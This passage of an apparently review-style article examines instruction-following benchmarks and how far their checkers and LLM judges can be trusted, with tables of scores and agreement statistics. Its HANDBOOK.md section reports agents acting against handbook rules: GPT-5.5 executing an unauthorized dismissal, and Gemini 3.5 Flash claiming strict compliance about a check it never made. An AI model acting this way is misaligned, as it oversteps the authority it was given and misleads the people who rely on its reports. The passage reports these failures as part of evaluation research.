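The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with DPO on the same 31,751 prompts. For DPO, they collected responses from five models and paired one that satisfied every constraint with one that missed at least one. They trained two versions of Tülu 3 8B, one fresh from supervised instruction tuning and one that had already been through a round of DPO:

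| Starting model | Training on constraints | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised tuning | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| After supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| After supervised tuning and DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| After supervised tuning and DPO | Reinforcement learning | 89.7 | 30.6 |

Pyatkin and colleagues report that reinforcement learning consistently did better on both tests. Its lead was 9 to 10 points on IFEval, but only 3.4 points for one starting model and 1.3 for the other on IFBench. IFBench has 300 prompts, so 1.3 points is four prompts, and chance could easily account for either IFBench lead. In this comparison, reinforcement learning had a clear advantage only on constraint types that the models had been trained on.

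Writing out reasoning may help more with unfamiliar types of constraint than with familiar ones. The researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no instruction tuning, with prompts that told it to reason before answering. It reached 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, built on the same base model but trained without those prompts, scored higher on IFEval (92.2%) and lower on IFBench (44.6%). The two runs also differed in other ways, including how long a response could be, so reasoning isn't the only possible cause. A developer who looked only at IFEval would have picked the model that did worse on the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench.

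A model's IFBench score can rise without any training on constraints. Wei and colleagues trained two models only on mathematics problems, and the models' average scores rose by 3.2 and 1.6 points on IFBench and by 6.5 and 7.9 points on IFEval. However, the number of prompts they solved at least once in 32 attempts fell. Training had made the models more consistent on prompts they could already solve, without extending the range of prompts they could solve.

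### Overfitting, or just harder constraints?

The low scores of 2025 may also be due to IFBench's constraints being harder than IFEval's, since the researchers chose many of them to be challenging. Leaving out commas is easy, while writing three sentences with the same number of characters would take most people several attempts. The researchers don't report how well people do on the test, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty is specific to models.

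IFEval's history supports this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues released it in 2023, no developer could have trained on its prompts or used its score as a target, but GPT-4 still passed 76.9% of the prompts. Much stronger models scored below 50% on IFBench when it was new. GPT-4 had surely seen many word limits and bullet points in training, so IFEval's constraint types weren't entirely new to it. But most of the gap between the two tests in 2025 could have existed without any overfitting to IFEval.

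Another result is hard to explain by unfamiliar constraint types alone. IFBench also has a version in which the model is given an answer to the plain request and has to rewrite it to satisfy a constraint. After training on ordinary single prompts, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 45.9% when it had to do the task and obey the constraints at once, but 71.7% when it only had to rewrite. Both versions use the same list of constraint types, so the model could often obey them when it didn't also have to work out an answer. The rewriting prompts may contain fewer constraints, which would explain part of the difference.

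A constraint can also be hard because it goes against what a model does by default. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 coding models on 60 tasks, and every model did worse on rules that oppose models' default behavior than on rules overall. Claude Opus 4.7 satisfied 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of those that opposed defaults, while GPT-5.5 satisfied 83.1% and 77.0%. Many of IFBench's constraints, such as writing each word on a new line, are both unfamiliar and contrary to default behavior, so its scores can't separate the effects of unfamiliarity from those of opposing defaults.

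Difficulty can't be the only cause either. If it were, models with greater general ability would do better on IFBench, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 20 points below Gemini 3 Flash. What developers train for clearly matters. The training experiments also show that gains from practice with a type, or with particular values, carry over only in part. I therefore think the 2025 gap reflects both difficulty and lack of practice, in unknown proportions. Training a model directly on IFBench's types and testing it on new prompts would help to separate the two. If that model still scored only 60%, the remaining failures would be due to difficulty rather than lack of practice.

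### A different handbook for every task

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow new rules written in a long document, a more common requirement at work than constraints such as avoiding a letter of the alphabet. Experts wrote ten company handbooks, two each for finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. For each of the 65 tasks, the test's designers changed rules in one handbook, such as who may approve a dismissal, what amount of money needs a manager's approval, or whether a lab result is valid for six months or twelve. No two tasks share the same set of rules, so a model that relies on a remembered handbook will make mistakes.

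The models work as agents in a simulated company, with files, email, chat, a calendar and other services. The median request is 53 words long, while the handbooks run from 20 to 124 pages. In one task, a colleague at a university asks for help scheduling exit interviews. The model has to work out who needs one from a 41-page handbook and a list of tickets, and account for later changes that the handbook's author emailed.

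Programs grade the result against 824 criteria, about 13 per task. Of these, 592 check for actions the handbook requires, and 232 check for forbidden actions. The calendar in the university task starts with 283 events and must end with exactly 286, so a model fails if it schedules the three interviews but also adds or deletes another event.

A trial counts as passed only if it meets every criterion. In July 2026, the best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 with maximum reasoning, passed 36.2% of trials. The best model from another developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%. All-or-nothing scoring explains much of why these rates are low, since a model that met each of 13 criteria independently 92% of the time would pass only about a third of trials. When the researchers allowed one missed criterion, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 21.9% to about 46%. They argue that a trial with a missed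 criterion shouldn't count as a success, because the missed criterion is often a safeguard, such as a required approval or a rule that puts a case on hold.

High scores on IFBench didn't predict success on this test:

| Model | IFBench, May 2026 | HANDBOOK.md, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54–59% | 10.4% |

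But an agent can fail on HANDBOOK.md for many reasons besides an inability to follow new rules. It may never open the right file, may use a tool badly, or may lose track of a fact over the 30 or so tool calls in a typical trial. In a finance task, Claude Opus 4.8 understood the handbook's approval rule and looked for a violation. It found that the approval for a $7,500 expense came from the account of the junior analyst who had incurred it, which the handbook didn't allow. But it then confused the analyst with the company's financial controller and cleared the expense.

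Other failures are closer to disobedience. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorize a dismissal. A vice president who was not one of them demanded a dismissal by email, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial that the researchers examined. In one trial, it did so after searching for written authorization and finding none. In a pharmacy task, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a lab result that had expired the day before. It never opened the lab report, but wrote that it had followed the handbook strictly.

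The test also doesn't show how much the altered rules contribute to these failures, because Panavas and colleagues report no scores for the original handbooks, on which a model might have done just as badly. The alterations are better understood as protection against memorization, but that protection is incomplete because the researchers have released all 65 tasks with their altered handbooks and grading programs. A future model could train on them.

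### Do artificial constraints predict ordinary use?

IFBench takes its requests from real users but adds constraints those users didn't ask for. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of these constraints may seem unnatural, partly because a program has to be able to check each one. This is a common compromise. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered any evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure.

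Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built *WILDIFEVAL* from requests whose constraints users had written themselves. They took the opening messages of conversations on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and removed those about code or in languages other than English. A language model then picked out the requests that most clearly contained constraints, and GPT-4o split these into separate constraints. The test has 7,523 requests and 24,731 different constraints. One user wanted a poem about a puppy who is nervous about being adopted, and asked for 16 lines, a mention of the puppy's black spots, and at least two lines of dialogue from the new family.

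Constraints like these are mostly about content, most commonly what to include, avoid or emphasize. The best of 14 models satisfied every constraint in about 70% of requests. Models did best on emphasis and worst on length, especially exact numbers of words or syllables. A benchmark of length and format rules would therefore concentrate on models' weakest areas, and could make them look less useful than they are for typical requests.

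Lior and colleagues found a Kendall correlation of 0.90 between the ranking of models on their test, which uses real constraints, and the ranking on IFEval, which uses artificial ones. The correlation with MMLU, a general-knowledge test, was even higher, at 0.96, so both correlations may largely reflect differences in general ability. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat very small ones on almost any test. Among models of similar ability, IFEval scores might be much less predictive of performance on real constraints.

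Tests that use real requests can also be contaminated. The Chatbot Arena conversations come from a public dataset, so models may have trained on the same requests. Pyatkin and colleagues reduced this risk by using unreleased WildChat conversations, but no user had chosen the constraints they tested.

A company can avoid both problems by testing on its own traffic. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, describe a Russian-language model that serves more than 200 applications inside one company. When they analyzed its errors, failures to follow instructions or formats made up 37.9% of them. They therefore trained a version of the model on synthetic constraints, which they had expanded from 54 handwritten ones, and another version on general requests mixed with some from the company. They compared both with the model they had started from:

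| Training | Russian version of IFEval | Test of real company requests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.7 | 66.0 |
| Synthetic constraints | 82.7 | 64.3 |
| General and company requests | 77.3 | 70.7 |

Scores on the two tests moved in opposite directions each time. Training on constraints improved the model's score on constraints but not its results on the company's work, even though the reward included a penalty for poor answers, meant to prevent the kind of quality loss that Pyatkin and colleagues saw. The fall of 1.7 points could be due to chance, and because the company test grades the answer as a whole, it might miss better compliance with a format. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a higher IFEval score will mean fewer of the errors users encounter. The final system combined the weights of separately trained versions and scored 69.6 on the company test.

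A random sample of the company's requests would contain many near-duplicates, because much of its traffic comes from templates in which only a name or a number changes. So Tsymboi and colleagues grouped requests by template and chose varied examples from each, in proportion to the square root of how often the template occurred. A template used 10,000 times gets ten times as many test prompts as one used 100 times, instead of a hundred times as many. Some of their training requests came from the same logs. They removed those that closely matched test prompts, but the training and test requests still shared the same applications and usual constraints. The test therefore measures how well the model does the company's current work, and is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new application.

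## How far can the graders be trusted?

A checker always gives the same verdict on the same response, but that verdict can be wrong. An LLM judge misses many broken constraints and may reverse its verdict when a tester repeats the question. Either kind of error changes a model's score even though the model hasn't changed.

### What a checker counts

A checker tests a stand-in for the constraint. A person recognizes a sentence by its grammar and meaning, while a simple program splits the text wherever a period, question mark or exclamation mark comes before a space. In the examples below, the program uses this rule for sentences and treats anything between two spaces as a word:

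| Constraint | Response | What the program finds | Program's verdict | Reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two sentences | "I emailed Dr. Lopez. She agreed." | 3 sentences | missed | met |
| Exactly two sentences | "1. Boil the water. 2. Add the tea." | 4 sentences | missed | met |
| At most five words | "The shop is open - usually." | 6 words | missed | met |
| At most five words | "Please-send-the-report-before noon today." | 3 words | met | missed |
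| Begins with the letter H | "# History", formatted as a heading | "#" comes first | missed | met |

Vasileva audited the checkers in her test and found many errors of this kind. Markdown, the symbols that models use for headings and bold type, caused 892 errors. If a model put the first letter of each line of an acrostic in bold, for instance, the checker compared asterisks with the required letters. Numbered lists caused another 379. In one example, the checker counted five sentences as eight because of periods inside a block of computer code. Removing code and formatting before counting would prevent many of these errors, and prompt writers can also specify what counts as a sentence.

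Formatting affects some models' scores much more than others'. *LexInstructEval* (2025), a test of 2,475 English and Chinese prompts about exact words, sentences and paragraphs, uses strict and loose scoring much as IFEval does. Loose scoring raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 50.9% to 59.1%, but o3's only from 70.2% to 74.2%. Some of the extra passes may be real violations that loose scoring missed.

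Some verdicts depend on a choice that the prompt doesn't settle. Claude Opus 4.6 failed the poem task by Xu and colleagues because it began a sentence with "Sea-light" instead of "Sea". The checker would have passed that sentence if it had split words at hyphens, which is also reasonable.

### Faults in published tests

A checker can also test something other than what the prompt requires. One IFEval prompt that Dong and colleagues corrected requires the "#" character at least four times, but the checker can count only the letters a to z. Another requires a separator of exactly six asterisks but shows seven, so a model that copies the example fails.

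If the 49 corrected prompts were all impossible to pass before correction, a perfect model would have scored only 91%. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can still pass some of the original prompts, for example by following the words "exactly 6" and ignoring the seven asterisks.

Language models introduce further errors when they write the checkers. *CCTU* (2026), a test of models that use software tools under constraints, had an LLM write a program to check for Markdown format. The program required a heading, a list and emphasized text, so human annotators changed it to accept any one of them. Another program, which should have checked only for valid JSON, also counted words, so a response that was too long would have lost credit under two constraints.

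Correcting a checker can also create problems. When Xu and colleagues updated ComplexIF's checking programs to match the latest IFBench code, the sample responses to three tasks stopped passing. The researchers kept those tasks and counted them as failures for every model. Three tasks out of 1,245 barely affect a total score, but scores from different versions of a checker aren't strictly comparable.

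### Judges and the 85% baseline

Testers mostly rely on LLM judges to check semantic constraints. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges reach the right verdict on a single constraint. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer 141 prompts from InFoBench and ComplexBench, because stronger models make fewer mistakes for a judge to find. Human annotators then labeled 653 constraints, marking 555 as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as missed.

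One prompt asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It satisfies the constraints on grammar and number of sentences but breaks the third, because "near", "lone" and "tree" contain an "e".

The judge gives each constraint one of the labels "yes", "partial" or "no". Let mᵢ be the number of constraints in prompt i, and let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge's label for constraint j matches the human label and 0 otherwise. Then

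Accuracy = (Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ mᵢ)

Accuracy is the share of labels that the judge gets right. Because 555 of the 653 constraints are met, a judge that always answers "yes" scores 85.0%.

Lee and colleagues therefore also report F1, which combines two measures. For missed constraints, precision is the share of the judge's "no" labels that are right, and recall is the share of missed constraints that the judge labels "no". Then

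F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a judge labels 60 constraints "no" and is right about 40 of them. Its precision is 67%. If 65 constraints should have been labeled "no", its recall is 62% and its F1 is 0.64. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the 33 partly met constraints count as much as the 555 met ones. A judge that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.92 for that label and zero for the other two, so its macro-F1 is 0.31.

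The researchers also measured how consistent the judges were. They ran each judge five times on the same material, with some randomness in its output, and counted the constraints that didn't get the same label every time. In a separate test without randomness, they rearranged the judge's prompt, for instance by reordering the constraints, and counted how often a label changed.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Labels differed in five runs | Label changed after rearranging the prompt |
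|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.60 | 6.6% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.64 | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 82.2% | 0.59 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 84.8% | 0.60 | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.9% | 0.62 | 14.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 85.3% | 0.53 | 24.2% | 6.3% |
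| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.44 | 35.4% | 10.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, but it got only about five more labels right than the "yes" baseline. Only three of the 11 setups tested beat the baseline.

These judges may still be useful despite their low accuracy. A judge that always said "yes" would score 85.0%, but so would a far more useful one that found all 98 of the constraints that weren't fully met and wrongly flagged 98 that were. Some of the errors also wouldn't matter in an ordinary yes/no test, which would usually count both "partial" and "no" as failures.

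Macro-F1 is a better measure, and every judge scored well above the baseline on it. But the judges' F1 was high for met constraints, lower for missed ones and lowest for partly met ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best macro-F1, 0.637. If its F1 for met constraints was about 0.9, its average for the other two labels was about 0.5. Most judges labeled partly met constraints "yes" more often than "partial", which would inflate a model's score.

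The table shows more label changes across repeated runs than after rewording, but five runs offer more chances for a disagreement than one comparison between an original and a rearranged prompt. When Lee and colleagues compared the runs two at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning gave different labels on 2.5% of constraints, compared with 6.2% after the prompt was rearranged. Paraphrasing or reordering the response changed 4.0% of its labels, even though people had checked that these edits didn't affect any constraint. A tester who only repeats the same judge prompt would therefore underestimate how unstable this judge is.

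### Finding violations

In IF-RewardBench, the larger test of judges by Wen and colleagues, annotators and programs had marked 74.6% of the constraints as satisfied. A separate group of people then graded the same responses, to show how well a judge could reasonably be expected to do:

| Judge | F1, satisfied constraints | F1, violated constraints |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
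| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 |

The judges perform similarly on satisfied constraints, where the best nearly match people, but differ widely on violated ones. Gemini 3 Pro has an F1 of 0.681 on violated constraints. If its precision and recall are equal, it misses about a third of violations, and about a third of the violations it reports aren't real. Llama 3.3 70B may do worse than a judge that marked every constraint as violated, which would have an F1 of about 0.4. This comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over prompts.

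Judges did best on constraints about numbers and format. They did worst on style and on constraints that depend on a social situation, and these were also the constraints where they trailed people most. Responses from stronger models were harder to judge, probably because they were better and differed less from one another. If so, grading will become harder as models improve.

Judges with similar error rates already provide training rewards. Goldstein and colleagues compared LIFT-Bench's judge, Gemma 4 31B, with human annotators and found an F1 of 0.73. A model trained on LIFT-Train therefore sometimes earns credit for content missing from its response. But F1 scores from different tests aren't directly comparable, because they depend on how common each label is.

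### How much do people agree?

People's F1 of 0.744 on violated constraints shows that the human labels are themselves debatable. Researchers usually measure such disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two graders agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each passed 90% of constraints at random, they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If two real graders with the same pass rates agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and complete agreement.

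In IF-RewardBench, two annotators working independently agreed on 92% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.67. An inspector then resolved their differences, and a later group of annotators agreed with the final verdicts 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. Wen and colleagues cite the higher figure as evidence of almost perfect agreement. But the later annotators saw the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, which would have made them more likely to agree. The lower figure is a better guide to how often two people reach the same verdict on their own.

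Agreement was higher in MCJudgeBench, where three annotators separately labeled the same tenth of the material. Kappa for each pair was between 0.81 and 0.93. The benchmark excluded tasks that relied on culturally specific knowledge, which may have made its constraints easier to label.

### Three judges, the same responses

A test that uses one judge can't show how much its scores depend on that judge. Xu and colleagues therefore had three judges grade the same saved responses to ComplexIF's mainly semantic tasks. The share of tasks that a model passed depended on who was judging:

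| Model tested | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B | Judge: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 69.5% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.5% | 62.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3% | 55.5% | 48.0% |
| Average of 14 models | 68.1% | 64.3% | 61.2% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores that judges gave the same model averaged 7.1 points and reached 8.7. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. Two papers using different judges could report scores of 73.3% and 82.0% for identical responses from Claude Opus 4.6.

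The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, though. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was at least 0.97 for every pair of judges.

Two judges gave the same verdict on single criteria 93% to 95% of the time. But each judge passed about 90% of the criteria, so they would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64.

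A judge might also favor its own responses. Xu and colleagues checked this for GPT-OSS 120B, which scored its own responses 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did on average. The gap was larger for Qwen3.5 4B's responses, at 3.9 points, so Xu and colleagues found no clear sign of self-preference.

The same calculation is less reassuring for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored both itself and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 8 points above the average of the other two judges. These were its two largest bonuses, and its bonus for models from other companies averaged about 5 points. This could be favoritism, but Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote these tasks and their criteria, so Claude models may simply interpret the criteria the same way.

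### Why rankings can hold when verdicts don't

Judges disagree partly because some are consistently stricter than others. If one judge is stricter with every model, all the scores fall together and the ranking stays the same. All-or-nothing scoring makes the difference between judges look larger. Suppose a task has seven criteria and a model's results on them are independent. If one judge passes 95% of criteria and another passes 94%, the model passes about 70% of tasks with the first judge and 65% with the second.

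The rest of the disagreement varies from one criterion to the next, and much of it averages out as the number of criteria grows. If a judge got 6% of verdicts wrong at random, chance would typically move the constraint-level score by about 3.4 percentage points over 50 criteria, but only about 0.3 points over the 7,959 criteria that the judges graded for each model in ComplexIF.

Rankings also look stable because the models' average scores differ so much, ranging from 53.0% to 76.5%. An error of a few points can change the order only of models with close scores. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 above Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the other two judges reversed that order.

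A judge can show which of two very different models follows more constraints, but its results for a single constraint type are less reliable. If one model satisfies 80% of 50 tone constraints and another satisfies 84%, the difference is two verdicts, which a different judge could easily reverse. Verdicts on single responses are even less reliable. With seven criteria and a 5% chance of error on each, a judge makes at least one mistake on about 30% of responses, and one mistake can turn a pass into a fail.

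Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they're right, because three models may make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues average the three scores, which makes the result depend less on any one judge. But they didn't compare the judges' verdicts with human ones, so their data can't show whether the average is closer to what people would decide.

### More reasoning and more votes

A tester can give the judge more time to reason. When Wen and colleagues turned off GLM-4.6's reasoning, the correlation between its ranking of responses and the human ranking fell from 0.422 to 0.284. In MCJudgeBench, reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four judges that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it. But it also made some of them less consistent. Across five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave differing labels on 14.1% of constraints with reasoning and 2.9% without.

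Majority voting removes some of this randomness. Five votes from GLM-4.6 raised its correlation from 0.422 to 0.484, and further votes added nothing. Qwen3-32B's correlation rose from 0.285 to at most 0.298. Voting can't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time, which may be why the gains were small.

### One constraint at a time

Giving the judge a list of constraints helped it rank responses in IF-RewardBench, but didn't always help with the simpler task of picking the best one. Wen and colleagues had judges choose from eight responses to each of 300 new prompts, and people then checked how many constraints the chosen responses satisfied. GPT-5-mini's choices satisfied 83.8% of constraints when it used the list and 85.7% when it instead compared whole responses in pairs. Eight of the 12 general-purpose models tested did better without the list.

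Ties may explain this. If the judge marks three responses as each satisfying four of five constraints, the list gives them equal scores. The researchers averaged the quality of tied responses. Pairwise comparison can separate them. A list is still better for a tester who needs to know which constraints failed.

In both IF-RewardBench and MCJudgeBench, the judge marks the whole list in one go. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, come closer to testing whether separate questions work better. Their test, VIFBench, has 820 pairs of a prompt and a response. In 391 pairs the response satisfies the whole prompt, and in 429 it breaks at least one constraint. They compared five methods, all using GPT-4.1:

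| Method | Bad responses accepted (of 429) | Good responses rejected (of 391) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 347 | 2 | 57.4% | 69.1% |
| One verdict, with an optimized step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Debate between three roles | 117 | 60 | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| A separate question for each constraint | 81 | 49 | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| Separate checks, with programs where possible | 23 | 18 | 95.0% | 94.8% |

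When asked for one overall verdict, GPT-4.1 accepted 81% of the bad responses. Its F1 for identifying responses that satisfy the prompt was 69.1%, barely better than the 65% it would get by accepting everything. FGIV also relied on a single verdict, but with a different model and question.

The step-by-step prompt made the judge much stricter, but it then rejected 44% of the good responses. Asking separate questions led to fewer errors of both kinds than the debate did. Some of this gain may come from the logic program that the last two methods use to combine the answers.

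### Adding programs and formal logic

Su and colleagues call their full method neuro-symbolic because it combines a language model with formal logic. It works in three stages:

1. A language model lists the constraints in the prompt and writes a logical formula that connects them. For example, "describe the painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise" becomes (animal → English) and (no animal → Chinese).
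2. The model decides whether a program can check each constraint. If so, it writes the program, and otherwise it writes a short question for an LLM judge. It gets several attempts to repair a program that crashes, and falls back on the judge if they fail.
3. A solver, a program that evaluates logical formulas, combines the results into one verdict and identifies any constraint that failed.

Checking the verifiable constraints with programs raised F1 from 84.0% to 94.8%, mainly because GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. In all 23 cases where the system accepted a bad response, GPT-4.1 had altered the response while passing it to the checker, so the program tested text that the original model hadn't written. The system also rejected 18 good responses, 12 of them because the judge gave wrong answers on semantic constraints.

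The method needs a capable model. GPT-4o-mini put constraints in the wrong category in 508 of the 820 prompts. For a constraint on the topic of education, it wrote a program that searched for the word "education". When it gave one overall verdict, it accepted almost everything. The full method stopped this and raised its accuracy from 54.1% to 60.4%, but its F1 fell from 66.6% to 37.3%, and neither version would be much use as a grader.

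The gain for GPT-4.1 may also be smaller on other tests. VIFBench covers eight types of verifiable constraint but only two semantic ones, tone and topic, which Su and colleagues chose because they are relatively objective. The programs could check a smaller share of the constraints on a test made up mostly of semantic ones.

*LexInstructEval* doesn't need a model to interpret the prompt, because its designers write the rule first and produce the prompt from it. Each rule has three parts: a procedure that locates the relevant text, a relation and a value. To check that the second sentence of the first paragraph has more than five words, the procedure selects the paragraph, then the sentence, then counts its words. The relation is "more than" and the value is 5. A rule that applies to every paragraph is broken if any paragraph fails it.

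The grammar also blocks rules that make no sense, such as one that checks whether a sentence, rather than its word count, is greater than 5. Templates turn the rules into ordinary language, and people check the result. This should prevent errors like the IFEval prompt about "#", where the checker couldn't test what the prompt asked for. Every rule also specifies which part of the response to check, which solves the problem of scope.

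In a sample of 500 cases, the program agreed with human experts 97% of the time. The 3% disagreement rate, about 15 cases, is close to the 2.9-point gap between the two best models on the test, o3 (70.2%) and o4-mini (67.3%). The effect of these disagreements depends on whether they favor particular models. The comparison didn't include an LLM judge, so it doesn't show how much the grammar improves on one. The grammar also can't express semantic constraints such as "be polite".
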